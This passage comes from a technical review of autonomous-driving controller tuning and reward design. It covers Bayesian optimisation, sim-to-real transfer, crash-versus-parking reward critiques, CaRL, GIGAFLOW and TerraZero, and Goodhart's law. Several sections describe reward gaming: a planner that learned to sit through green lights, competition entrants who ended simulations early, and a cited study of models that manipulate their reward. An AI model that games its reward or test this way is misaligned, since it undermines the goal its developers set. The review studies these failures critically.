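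g = Σⱼ (mⱼ/M) Σₖ wₖsⱼₖ

Here sⱼₖ is the grade for measure k in scenario j, wₖ is the weight on that measure, mⱼ is the number of time samples in the scenario, and M is the total number of samples over all scenarios. Long scenarios count for more, so two minutes of straight road would have four times the influence of a 30-second U-turn. A separate measure of tracking error on sharp bends partly offsets this. Other measures include the largest distance from the path and how often the car strays so far that the planner has to restart.

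The tuner predicts scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar settings get similar scores. For any untried setting h, the model gives a predicted score μ(h) and a standard deviation σ(h), which is small near settings already tried and large far from them. The tuner simulates the setting with the highest μ(h) + κσ(h), where a larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty, and then refits the model with the new score.

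Suppose the model predicts 80 ± 1 for one setting and 76 ± 5 for another. With κ = 2 their values are 82 and 86, so the tuner tries the second, less certain setting, but with κ = 0.5 they are 80.5 and 78.5, so it tries the first. Many tuners instead use expected improvement, which averages the amount by which a setting might beat the best score so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

For Apollo's full set of 11 controller parameters, the tuner took about 800 rounds and six to seven hours. The paper puts manual tuning at 120 hours and calls the tuner about 18 times faster. The 120 hours counts five days at 24 hours each, so with eight-hour working days the tuner would be about six times faster. The tuner's total time is consistent with a faster statistical model it offers, which took about 30 seconds a round, compared with about 120 seconds for the Gaussian process.

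Baidu road-tested only a two-parameter part of the controller, which compensates for delay in the steering mechanism. Switching it on cut the largest lateral error from 112% of the allowed limit to 44%. However, the baseline had no compensation, and the automatic settings were close to those that engineers had already found by hand. The test shows that the compensation works and that the tuner can find sensible settings for it. The claimed improvement over manual tuning comes from the 11-parameter version, which the team had tested only in simulation.

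Engineers set the weights wₖ by hand, so they still use their judgement, but on the grading formula instead of the controller's gains. This saves work because they can reuse the same weights on different vehicles. For planners, the paper suggests learning the weights from human driving with a method like Fan and colleagues', so that human trajectories get better grades than generated ones. It also requires a small margin between the grades, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy the training objective perfectly.

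*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization directly on hardware. The vast majority tuned fewer than ten parameters. Bayesian optimization can succeed with tens of trials where deep reinforcement learning may need millions, because the controller's structure already contains much of the knowledge about how to drive. That structure also limits performance, since no parameter setting can make a controller do something its design doesn't allow.

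### Tuning on the vehicle itself

If a few dozen trials are enough, developers can run them on the vehicle and avoid simulator error. In *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tuned four steering and speed gains this way on a small three-wheeled Honda robot, which drove one lap at 2 m/s for each setting. Engineers had previously needed about 40 trials to find a good setting by hand. Over 32 laps, the lowest objective value fell 9%, from 2,076 to 1,888. The settings for 15 of those laps were chosen in advance to give the optimizer's model initial data.

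On real laps, two settings close to the hand-tuned one made the robot unstable, as did several that the optimiser chose while it still had little data. The scores are also noisy, because sensors drift and conditions change from lap to lap. Zheng and colleagues warn that noise can put settings in the wrong order, and that a small number of allowed laps leaves no room for repeats. The lowest of 32 noisy scores is probably due partly to luck, so the true improvement may be less than 9%. The next lap used similar gains and scored 1,927, which would make the improvement about a fifth smaller.

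Another weakness is that the objective divides the sum of the errors by their median, to put position and heading on a common scale. If the median comes from the same lap, as the formula suggests, doubling every error on a lap would leave its cost unchanged. The cost would then reward consistent errors more than small ones. This would explain why the cost fell by 9% while the average distance from the path fell by only 2%, from 42.4 to 41.5 cm. The largest distance fell by 18%, as would be expected if the cost rewards consistency.

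On a full-size car, an unstable trial could injure someone. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, restrict the search to settings that past trials imply are safe. Suppose a car stayed y metres inside the edge of the track with setting θ, with a measurement error of at most E. If changing the setting by one unit can never change that margin by more than L metres, a new setting θ′ is safe when

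y − E − L·‖θ − θ′‖ ≥ 0

With a margin of 1 metre, an error of 0.2 metres and L = 4, the tuner may move up to 0.2 units from the tested setting. Each safe lap then extends the region the tuner may explore. The team tuned a steering controller on a test car this way, and the car never left the track or broke any other safety limit.

This guarantee depends on L. If L is too small, the tuner may try a dangerous setting, and if L is too large, the search hardly leaves its starting point. Menn and colleagues suggest estimating L from simulation data or by testing how sensitive the car is to each parameter. A simulator that makes the car look less sensitive than it is could therefore put a real trial at risk, even though every score comes from the road. But engineers can discuss L in physical terms, whereas earlier methods relied on a mathematical bound that is very hard to check and that users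 replaced with guesses in practice.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Multi-fidelity optimisation uses many cheap, less accurate trials to reduce the number of expensive, accurate ones. For their Volkswagen Golf, Zhao and colleagues model the real cost of a setting θ as

J_real(θ) = ρ·J_sim(θ) + δ(θ)

The scaling factor ρ covers errors that affect all settings in proportion, as when a simulator understates every cost by a fifth. The correction δ, a second Gaussian process, covers errors that depend on the setting. In the earlier steering-gain example, the real car produced twice the simulated jerk of k, so ρ is 1 and δ is k. A tuner that learned this correction would find the right gain without changes to the simulator.

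The team first ran 80 simulated trials. The first 40 explored the whole range of settings, and the rest searched for settings with low costs. The team then tested only on the car. This order suits carmakers, which usually simulate early and test on the track late. The best of the 17 settings tried on the car had a cost 26% lower than that of the hand-tuned setting and 8.5% lower than that of the setting with the lowest simulated cost.

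However, the road trials provide little evidence about the correction δ, because the best setting was the first one tried, before there was any real data to learn it from. Zhao and colleagues also report only one cost for each setting, so it is unclear whether the 8.5% advantage is larger than the normal variation between laps. The 26% advantage over manual tuning is more convincing, partly because the best simulated setting also beat the manual one, by 20%.

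Better evidence for the correction comes from experiments that used one simulated car in place of the real one and a second as its simulation. The team deliberately introduced an error into the second car by reducing its mass by 300 kg, moving its front axle by 10 cm or raising its peak tyre force by 3%. In each case, the combined model came within about 0.01 of the lowest possible cost in ten trials on the "real" car, faster than a tuner that started with no simulated data. With a 10% error in tyre force, the simulated data still helped, but the search took noticeably longer than with a 1% error.

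The five failed laps on the real car happened while the optimiser was exploring uncertain regions, as the method requires, and the car was following a path planned close to the limit of its tyres' grip. Zhao and colleagues plan to add safety limits like those Menn and colleagues use.

### How well tuned settings transfer

In *Bayesian Optimization for Learning Nonlinear MPC in Autonomous Agent Navigation*, Ortolani, Voss and colleagues (2026) tested whether parameters tuned entirely in simulation could be used unchanged on a real ground robot. The robot used a predictive controller, which plans several seconds ahead and recalculates many times a second. They tuned 11 parameters over 120 simulated trials in an open space and an office. In a real room with furniture and people moving about, the robot reached its goal in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 5 of 10 for hand-tuned parameters. The 90%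 success rate in the paper's abstract comes from simulation, where the tuned robot succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and the hand-tuned one in 13.

Ten real runs with each setting are too few to establish an improvement. If the parameters made no difference, chance alone would split the 13 successes at least as unevenly as 8 to 5 about 35% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 44% to 97% for the tuned robot and 19% to 81% for the hand-tuned robot. If the true rates were 80% and 50%, the team would need about 40 runs with each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Still, the real result is in the same direction as the simulated one, and it makes a disastrous failure of transfer unlikely.

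The robot was also a four-legged Unitree Go2. A separate controller moved its legs, so the tuned controller only had to request a speed and a rate of turn. The robot could step sideways, which a car can't do, and a car's tyres and steering delay affect the result much more at speed. The study is therefore better evidence about steering around obstacles at walking pace than about cars.

Some parameters transfer much worse than others. *RLPP* (2025) reports an example in the opposite direction, from a real scaled-down race car to a simulator. The car was tuned on a real track until it could lap as fast as possible ten times in a row. One of the tuned parameters was the look-ahead distance, which is how far along the path the controller aims. With the same distance in the simulator, the car crashed repeatedly because its simulated handling was too inaccurate. A parameter like this partly compensates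 for how a particular vehicle responds, so its best value can change with the vehicle even if the objective stays the same.

Close agreement on a total score does not rule out this problem. In *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a full-size autonomous race car's best lap took 58.763 seconds on the track and 58.829 in simulation, a difference of about 0.1%. The paper cautions that lap time is an aggregate that hides differences between the real and simulated powertrains. The simulated car also begins to oversteer slightly earlier than the real one. An engineer could reasonably use this simulator to predict lap times, but would need to compare steering and sliding corner by corner before using it to tune the gains that control them.

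## Reward functions for planners trained by reinforcement learning

A mistake in a conventional planner's weights has limited effects because the planner's structure rules out most bad driving. A neural network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning lacks this protection. CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues trained in CARLA, started with about two million random parameters. Everything it learned about lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians came from the simulator and the reward function, so a mistake in the reward could have taught it to drive in unintended ways.

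### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues wrote the standard critique of driving rewards. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, usually with the help of the original researchers, because the papers alone seldom gave enough information. They propose eight checks:

| Check | Fault it looks for |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results |
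| Preference order | A higher total for a drive that people agree is worse |
| Indifference point | Tolerance of more risk than people accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward, so that a planner learns it |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about but the reward leaves out |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | A reward adjusted until the planner trained on it looks good |
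| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the time step or the events that end a drive |

Failing any of the first four checks is a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. Warnings were common. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the planner drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the training algorithm, scenarios and training length the team used while tuning it.

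### Reward shaping

In reward shaping, the designer rewards the desired outcomes, such as arriving without a crash, and also rewards behaviour that the designer thinks will help, such as staying near the lane centre. Designers do this because when the only reward comes at the end of a ten-minute drive, it is hard to work out which of the planner's thousands of actions mattered.

Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, and two more were arguable cases. The rewards encouraged planners to overtake, steer straight, keep away from other vehicles or stay in lane. Each of these behaviours is usually sensible but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one reviewed study, which used a racing game, the cars failed to learn the best line round the track partly because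 the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle.

Shaping can be harmless if the designer follows certain rules. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it does not change which policy is best if each shaping reward is the change in some score Φ of the car's situation. Leaving aside the discounting of future rewards, the shaping reward at each step is

F = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Over a whole drive, the intermediate terms cancel, so the shaping rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every drive, this total is −Φ(start) regardless of what the car did in between. The shaping therefore cannot change the ranking of drives that start in the same place.

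Suppose Φ is the number of metres covered along the route. The car gains a point for each metre forwards, loses one for each metre backwards, and gives back all its points when the drive ends, whether at the destination or in a crash. The points guide learning, but a separate reward for arriving determines which drive is best. Many driving rewards break the rule by letting the car keep its points for progress after a crash. Of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that it was harmless.

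### Crashing compared with staying parked

Knox and colleagues tested whether reward functions rank drives sensibly by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. They assume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions they studied in detail, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

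One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA. It gives one point per metre of progress, so a successful 1 km drive earns about 1,003 points, a drive that crashes halfway earns 501 and a parked car earns 0. The reward also penalises collision damage, but with a weight of only 0.00002. By Knox and colleagues' account of the units, wrecking the car loses only as many points as 0.02 millimetres of progress would earn. A crash lowers the total mainly because the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. A planner that can finish safely will therefore still do so, but one that cannot will earn more by setting off and crashing than by staying parked.

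Another of the seven belongs to the racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The other six were for simulated road driving.

### The indifference point

The two remaining rewards ranked parking above crashing, but that does not show how much crash risk they tolerate. To find out, Knox and colleagues add a drive that reaches its destination and ask how likely success must be for driving to be worth as much as staying parked. If p is that probability and G is the total reward for a drive, then

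G(park) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash at the break-even point:

p/(1 − p) = (G(park) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(park))

Since each crash happens halfway along a trip of length L, the distance driven per crash is

D = L × (p/(1 − p) + 0.5)

If a completed 10 km trip is worth 100 points, a drive that ends in a crash totals −10, and parking scores 0, a planner breaks even with parking when it completes one trip for every ten crashes. If each crash happens after 5 km, ten crashes and one complete trip cover 60 km, so D, the break-even distance per crash, is 6 km. A planner that crashes every 7 km therefore scores higher than a parked car. To require a million kilometres per crash, the designer would have to lower the crash total to about −10 million, or to about −100 million if the trips were 1 km long and still worth 100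 points.

LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, has the strictest of the nine rewards. Its 40-metre trips score about −31 if the car arrives, −120 if it stands still until time runs out, and −2,342 if it crashes, so D is about 1.02 km. The paper prints the crash total as −516, which omits the speed-dependent part, but its final figure uses the full penalty. The other reward that gives parking a higher score than crashing is for a planner that crosses intersections, and it breaks even at 0.11 km per crash.

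For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. They multiplied that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol. Under all nine rewards, a planner could crash more often than these teenagers and still score higher than a parked car. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, it could crash about 2,000 times as often. Police reports miss minor bumps that a simulator counts, but this is very unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

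The break-even distance does not predict how often a trained planner will crash, because the planner still gets a higher total reward by arriving safely. But the same totals determine how much added crash risk is worthwhile for a given gain in reward. In the 10 km example, crashing instead of arriving lowers the total by 110 points. A risky overtake that gains one point is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a crash. With a crash total of −10 million, the limit would be an added chance of about one in ten million.

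### Why designers keep crash penalties low

Very large crash penalties can teach a planner not to move. An untrained planner crashes constantly, and if each crash subtracts 10 million points, its best option is to stand still, so it gets no driving experience and never improves. In the 10 km example, if the chance of crashing on each trip is q, driving beats parking only when the total score for a trip that ends in a crash is above −100(1 − q)/q. That limit is −100 for a planner that crashes on half its trips, −9,900 for one that crashes on 1% of them, and about −10 million for one that crashes on one trip in 100,000.

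Knox and colleagues reply that the full penalty need not apply from the start. Developers can begin with a planner that already drives well enough, or start with a small penalty and raise it to the value they want as the planner improves. The small penalty is then a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward still describes the driving that people want.

This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues left the experiment to future work. The last stages look difficult because a planner that crashes once in a million kilometres provides very few crashes to learn from. CaRL trained on 300 million samples, which amount to only about 137,000 km at ten samples per second and its average test speed of 16.4 km/h. Developers who want extreme safety may therefore need to train planners deliberately on dangerous situations, or rank safety above progress instead of trading one off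 against the other.

Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that designers don't have to invent the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if a 10 km trip is worth $20, the formula gives driving the same reward as staying parked when there is one death per 5.8 million km. Breaking even with a parked car is only a minimum condition for a reward. Human drivers do much better than one death per 5.8 million km, so even a carefully priced reward can favor driving over parking at a higher risk than people already accept on the road.

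### CaRL and the green-light loophole

Many planners trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA used heavily shaped rewards. Roach, a planner from 2021, was rewarded at every step for being close to a desired speed, position and heading, all set by hand-written rules based on the road and traffic. This gives the planner constant guidance, but it also rewards copying the rules' mistakes, so the planner may never become much better than the rules.

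The desired speed also created a loophole. At a red light it is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step, with little risk of a collision. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly. When Jaeger and colleagues trained Roach, it sometimes learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red. In many training runs it eventually stopped doing this, but the final planners still approached green lights more slowly than usual. In one example, the car slowed from 4 m/s to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it, presumably because driving slowly raised the chance that the light would turn red before the car arrived.

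CaRL's reward removes the payment for waiting. At each time step it is

rₜ = RCₜ × Π pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points and a stationary car earns none. Each p is a soft penalty, which is 1 if the car obeys a rule and lower if it does not:

- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane makes progress worth nothing.
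- Exceeding the speed limit by 4 km/h halves the reward, and exceeding it by 8 km/h removes it.
- Drifting from the lane centre reduces the reward gradually, until it reaches zero at the lane marking.
- Failing a time-to-collision test halves the reward, as does breaking all six comfort limits. In CARLA, these penalties last for the next 500 simulator steps.

Serious infractions, such as a collision or running a red light, end the drive, so the car cannot earn the remaining points. T is an additional penalty of 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for everything else.

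Jaeger and colleagues compared this reward with Roach's at two batch sizes. A batch is the set of experience that the training algorithm averages over before each update to the network, and larger batches make it easier to share the work between many processors. The table gives the mean driving score over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
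|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batch, planners trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes and collected points for position and heading. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more experience reduces the random variation that helps a planner escape such a local optimum. CaRL's reward does not have this local optimum because it gives no points for standing still.

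With each reward at its better batch size, CaRL leads by only 4 points, which could easily be chance given five runs and this much variation. The stronger evidence for CaRL's reward is that it kept working at a larger scale. The driving score rose from 31 with 10 million samples and batches of 1,024 to 64 with 300 million samples and batches of 16,384. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but the reward explains only part of that gap. Better training settings alone had raised Roach to about 34, and CaRL had 30 times as much data and a wider view of the road. The rule-based planner PDM-Lite scored higher than CaRL, at 73, but it had advance information about each scenario that no real car would have.

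### Randomised rewards in GIGAFLOW

CaRL avoids balancing many rewards by turning most of them into multipliers on progress. GIGAFLOW, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), keeps many separate terms and trains one network to drive under many weightings. It uses self-play, in which the same network controls the cars on the road, so the traffic improves as the planner does. The network drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, without any human driving data.

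At the start of a simulated drive, each car receives its own randomly chosen reward weights, so one car might have a heavy penalty for collisions and another a light one. The network receives these weights as an input, along with the positions of nearby traffic. This teaches one policy to drive cautiously or assertively on demand, as *CounterPlay* (2026) explains. After training, the developer fixes the weights at a single setting. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same method, with a "careful-driver" setting for its tests.

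Randomising the reward weights exposes the planner to varied driving styles even though every car shares one network. It also lets developers change the planner's behaviour without retraining it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners in a similar way on a map of a real city and confirmed that different weights produced the intended range of behaviour.

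Developers still have to decide how much risk to accept for faster progress, but they can do so after training, when they can easily try a different balance. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that they also have to choose a range of weights to train on, instead of designing a single reward. That range limits which weights they can use later. For example, a network trained with collision penalties between 0 and 3 was never trained on a penalty of 10 million, so developers can't rely on its response to one.

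The method also needs many training samples. Jaeger and colleagues report that GIGAFLOW used a trillion samples to score 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, while a version of CaRL scored 93.1 with a billion. GIGAFLOW's simulator is so much faster that the two needed similar amounts of total computing. But a planner that learns from camera images would need a slower simulator and a larger network, so a method that uses fewer samples would have a clear advantage.

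GIGAFLOW's planner averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation, or nearly 3 million km at the average speed of about 18 km/h implied by the training figures. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GIGAFLOW scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions on a nuPlan test of 1,118 scenes, each 15 seconds long. Hitting a road user scores zero, so the planner had about 18 collisions or more in 4.7 hours of driving, roughly one every 16 minutes. The difference between the two results is very large, even allowing for the collisions that must be due to nuPlan's simulated cars, which sometimes behave abruptly, and its pedestrians, which don't react at all.

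Self-play may explain part of it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested planners after up to 100 billion steps of self-play and found that they almost never caused collisions among cars driven by the same planner. They did worse among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, particularly if they had trained with the more complex of two rewards. Planners trained together can learn to rely on one another's habits, and a crash penalty does not discourage this as long as all the planners in training share those habits. According to the study, GIGAFLOW's randomised weights reduced the problem, but this required ten days of training.

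### TerraZero

TerraZero, a simulator and training system from Applied Intuition, adds more variety to the traffic. It takes its road maps from real recordings and from CARLA, then adds parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers. Some of the other cars follow hand-written rules, so the planner does not train only against copies of itself. TerraZero also varies how strongly each car responds to its controls, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal amount.

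Its reward follows GIGAFLOW's. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal, but only if it is moving at less than 3 m/s, so that a planner cannot collect the point by racing through. A collision costs

α + 0.1v

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random weight between 0 and 3 that the car can observe. Smaller terms cover comfort, lane position and speed. Running a red light costs 3 + 0.1v, and a stop-line violation costs 5.

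On nuPlan with reactive traffic, TerraZero scored 94.2, GIGAFLOW 93.8 and the standard version of CaRL 90.6. Wu and colleagues leave out the version of CaRL that scored 93.1, which Jaeger and colleagues trained on twice as much data with a reward rebuilt around nuPlan's own weights. The best planners are therefore within about a point of each other, and choosing between a simple reward and randomised ones makes little difference to this score.

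TerraZero had a larger advantage on InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult scenes such as accident sites and blocked lanes. It scored 70.9, against 63.7 for the best earlier planner. Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the generated hazards, which resemble the test scenes. They also chose a separate set of reward weights for the network to receive on each benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from tuning at test time. On a larger version of InterPlan, most of the points TerraZero lost were for lack of progress, not for collisions. The company has not reported a test on a real vehicle but lists one as future work.

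### Fine-tuning on closed-loop outcomes

CaRL, GIGAFLOW and TerraZero all learn to drive from scratch. It would often be more convenient to start with a planner trained by imitation and improve it with rewards from closed-loop driving. In *Learning Diffusion Planners from World Feedback*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues tried this with diffusion planners, which produce a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one. Their reward covered safety, efficiency, comfort and performance in real-time use. They tested the approach in eight operating domains (combinations of places and driving conditions), using nuPlan and Autoware, an open-source driving system.

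The fine-tuned planners improved by no more than the normal variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed. In the CaRL experiments, the standard deviation between such runs ranged from 1 to 14 points of driving score, so a single lucky run could look like a real improvement. This kind of fine-tuning may still help slightly, but the study gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

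Li, Javanmardi and colleagues adjusted existing planners through a small set of additional weights, whereas CaRL and GIGAFLOW trained whole networks on hundreds of millions of samples or more, so the results do not contradict each other. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found that training on the reward moved some of the additional weights in the same direction in every domain and others in directions specific to one domain, so improvements in one place may not carry over to another. Other evidence also suggests that gains from fine-tuning are modest. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a diffusion planner refined by reinforcement learning scored 84.5 on nuPlan, less than 2 points above a well-known diffusion planner trained only by imitation.

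Pass-or-fail safety measures are a further obstacle. One way to improve a network is to calculate how a small change in its trajectory would change the score, then adjust the network to raise the score. But with a hard cut-off, such as NAVSIM's 0.9 seconds for time to collision, this calculation doesn't show which way to adjust it.

A designer can replace the cut-off with a smooth curve, at the cost of accuracy. Suppose the curve is

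1/(1 + e^(−(TTC − 0.9)/w))

where w sets its width. With w = 0.01 seconds, it almost exactly matches the official measure, but its slope at half a second is practically zero. With w = 0.5, the slope there is a useful 0.43 per second, but a trajectory with one second to spare, which should pass with a full score of 1, gets only 0.55. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues found this trade-off when they built a version of nuPlan's score that reproduces it exactly and allows such calculations. They propose training on a smooth approximation and adding a penalty based on the exact score.

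The trade-off mainly affects methods that follow the gradient of the score. The algorithm behind CaRL can learn from pass-or-fail results, as long as some attempts earn a higher reward than others. However, it needs many more attempts than those methods do, and if every attempt passes, the results give it no information about safety margins.

### Which faults persist

The biggest improvement since Knox and colleagues' review has been in reporting. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, only one fully described its reward, discounting, time step and the events that end a drive. The CaRL and TerraZero papers both include long tables of these details, but TerraZero's omits the range of distances to the goal, which is needed to calculate how much crash risk the reward allows.

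These reward functions still include shaping. Jaeger and colleagues aim to reward what the car should achieve and not how, but CaRL loses reward for leaving the lane centre, which the earlier review gives as an example of shaping. They kept this penalty because the planner ignored lanes without it. TerraZero rewards lane position, heading and speed, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* rewards speed along the lane.

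CaRL also fails the comparison between crashing and parking, because in CARLA a drive that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that, early in training, the planner would not lose reward for starting to drive, which is the objection that Knox and colleagues had tried to answer. Discounting further weakens the penalty for a crash. The algorithm discounts future reward by 1% per time step, so losing the rest of the route lowers the discounted reward about as much as losing the next ten seconds of progress. On a 1 km route at CaRL's average speed, a crash therefore lowers it by less than 6 points in total.

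For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues changed the reward after seeing planners drive aggressively. Scenes last 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early could then crash without losing any reward. In the new version, 60 of the 100 points come from lasting the full 15 seconds and 40 from progress. A parked car now gets 60 points and a crash halfway gets 49.6, so parking correctly scores higher than crashing. But the break-even distance is only 0.76 of a route, or about 114 metres per crash on a 150-metre route.

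TerraZero's reward also gives parking a higher score than crashing, but it allows about as much risk as the rewards of a decade ago. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 256 metres in one of TerraZero's 25.6-second training drives. If it drives smoothly and reaches one goal, it earns about 1 point, while a crash at that speed loses it between 1 and 4 points. The break-even point is then one crash every 0.4 to 1.2 km, close to the 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. The order of the penalties is also odd, because a stop-line violation loses the car 5 points, more than any collision at less than 20 m/s.

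A planner trained with these low penalties can still drive safely when safe driving also helps it make progress, as GIGAFLOW's record in its own simulator shows. The low penalties matter when safety and progress conflict, for example when the planner is deciding whether to pull out into a small gap in traffic.

Sisask and colleagues found that their planners exploited loopholes in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. They found that these faults partly explained why the planners did worse than GIGAFLOW. Self-play does not teach the rules missing from the reward, because cars that all ignore a stop sign can still learn to avoid each other. *CounterPlay* lists traffic violations and habits that clash with human driving among the known limitations of self-play.

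Comfort remains poorly specified. CaRL's comfort limits allow braking at up to 20 m/s² in CARLA, compared with about 4 m/s² in nuPlan. The CARLA limit is about twice what ordinary road tyres can achieve. Jaeger and colleagues set such wide limits because they had no human reference values for CARLA's simulated cars, and they warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

Even progress, the simplest part of the reward, does not quite match what passengers want. Knox and colleagues imagine one service that always stops halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. CaRL's reward gives both an average of 50 points, but most passengers would prefer a cancelled trip to being left halfway.

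## What happens when a planner is optimised against its score

CaRL and TerraZero learned from rewards their developers wrote for training. Many developers now use a benchmark's score as the reward instead, most often NAVSIM's PDMS. Others leave the trained planner unchanged and have the car search for a high-scoring trajectory at each step. Both methods usually raise the score. Whether they also improve the driving depends on how well the score measures driving quality, including for the unusual trajectories that optimisation produces.

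### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways optimising a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A planner that picks the candidate trajectory with the highest estimated score is partly picking the one with the most inflated estimate. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this with a simple model,

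M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average true value behind a measured value is

E[G | M] = M · σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²)

where σ_G² and σ_ξ² are their variances. If the variances are equal, a trajectory that looks 10 points better than average is really about 5 points better. Choosing it still helps, but less than the score suggests. The outcome can be much worse if the error is occasionally enormous. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher measure goes with a lower true value among the top scores. PDMS can't have such a tail because it stops at 100, but a scorer that occasionally gives full marks to a path through a parked car is dangerous for a similar reason.

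Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which it was correlated with the goal. Within the range that people normally keep, a longer gap to the car in front is safer. But a planner that made the gap as long as possible would drive dangerously slowly on a motorway.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but improving the measure does not improve the goal. Good drivers follow similar paths because they react to the same road, so a planner that reacts well to the road tends to stay close to the human's path. But a planner can also stay close to that path without reacting to the road. The network that matched human paths on nuScenes used only the car's own motion.

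In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, as CARLA entrants did when they ended simulations early to avoid penalties. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for a trained model that actively manipulates its reward. A planner can also find a loophole by trial and error, as Roach did when it learned to wait through green lights.

### Training on PDMS

Reinforcement learning on PDMS usually starts with a planner already trained by imitation. The planner proposes several plans for the same scene, NAVSIM's scoring program grades them, and training makes the plans that beat the group average more likely. *ReCogDrive* (2025), which combines a vision-language model with a diffusion planner, gained 2.8 points this way and reached 89.6. Its training objective kept an imitation term, and training collapsed when that term was too weak.

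The training algorithm can determine whether the score rises at all. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, calculates each plan's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the plan's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in an easy scene half the plans score 0.95 and half score 0.97, while in a hard scene half score 0 and half score 0.90. The better plans have an advantage of 1 in both scenes, so a trivial difference counts as much as avoiding a crash. Without the division, their advantages are 0.01 in the easy scene and 0.45 in the hard one.

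In *NoRD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with and without the division. Its PDMS rose from 76.7 to 77.2 with the division and from 76.7 to 85.6 without it.

### Searching against PDMS while driving

*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes TOAD, a search method that leaves the planner's weights unchanged. A car on the road cannot compute its true PDMS, which depends on what other road users do next, so TOAD uses a scorer, a neural network that predicts the score from sensor data.

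The search starts from the trajectory that the planner would have chosen. TOAD generates 64 variations of its acceleration and rate of turn, keeps the eight best, generates 64 more around those, and usually repeats this for five rounds. It looks for the controls u that maximise

J(u) = S(u) − λₐ‖u − u₀‖² − λ_c·C(u)

where S is the predicted score, u₀ is the planner's original choice and C measures how far the trajectory exceeds the comfort limits. The middle term is called the anchor because it keeps the search near the original trajectory.

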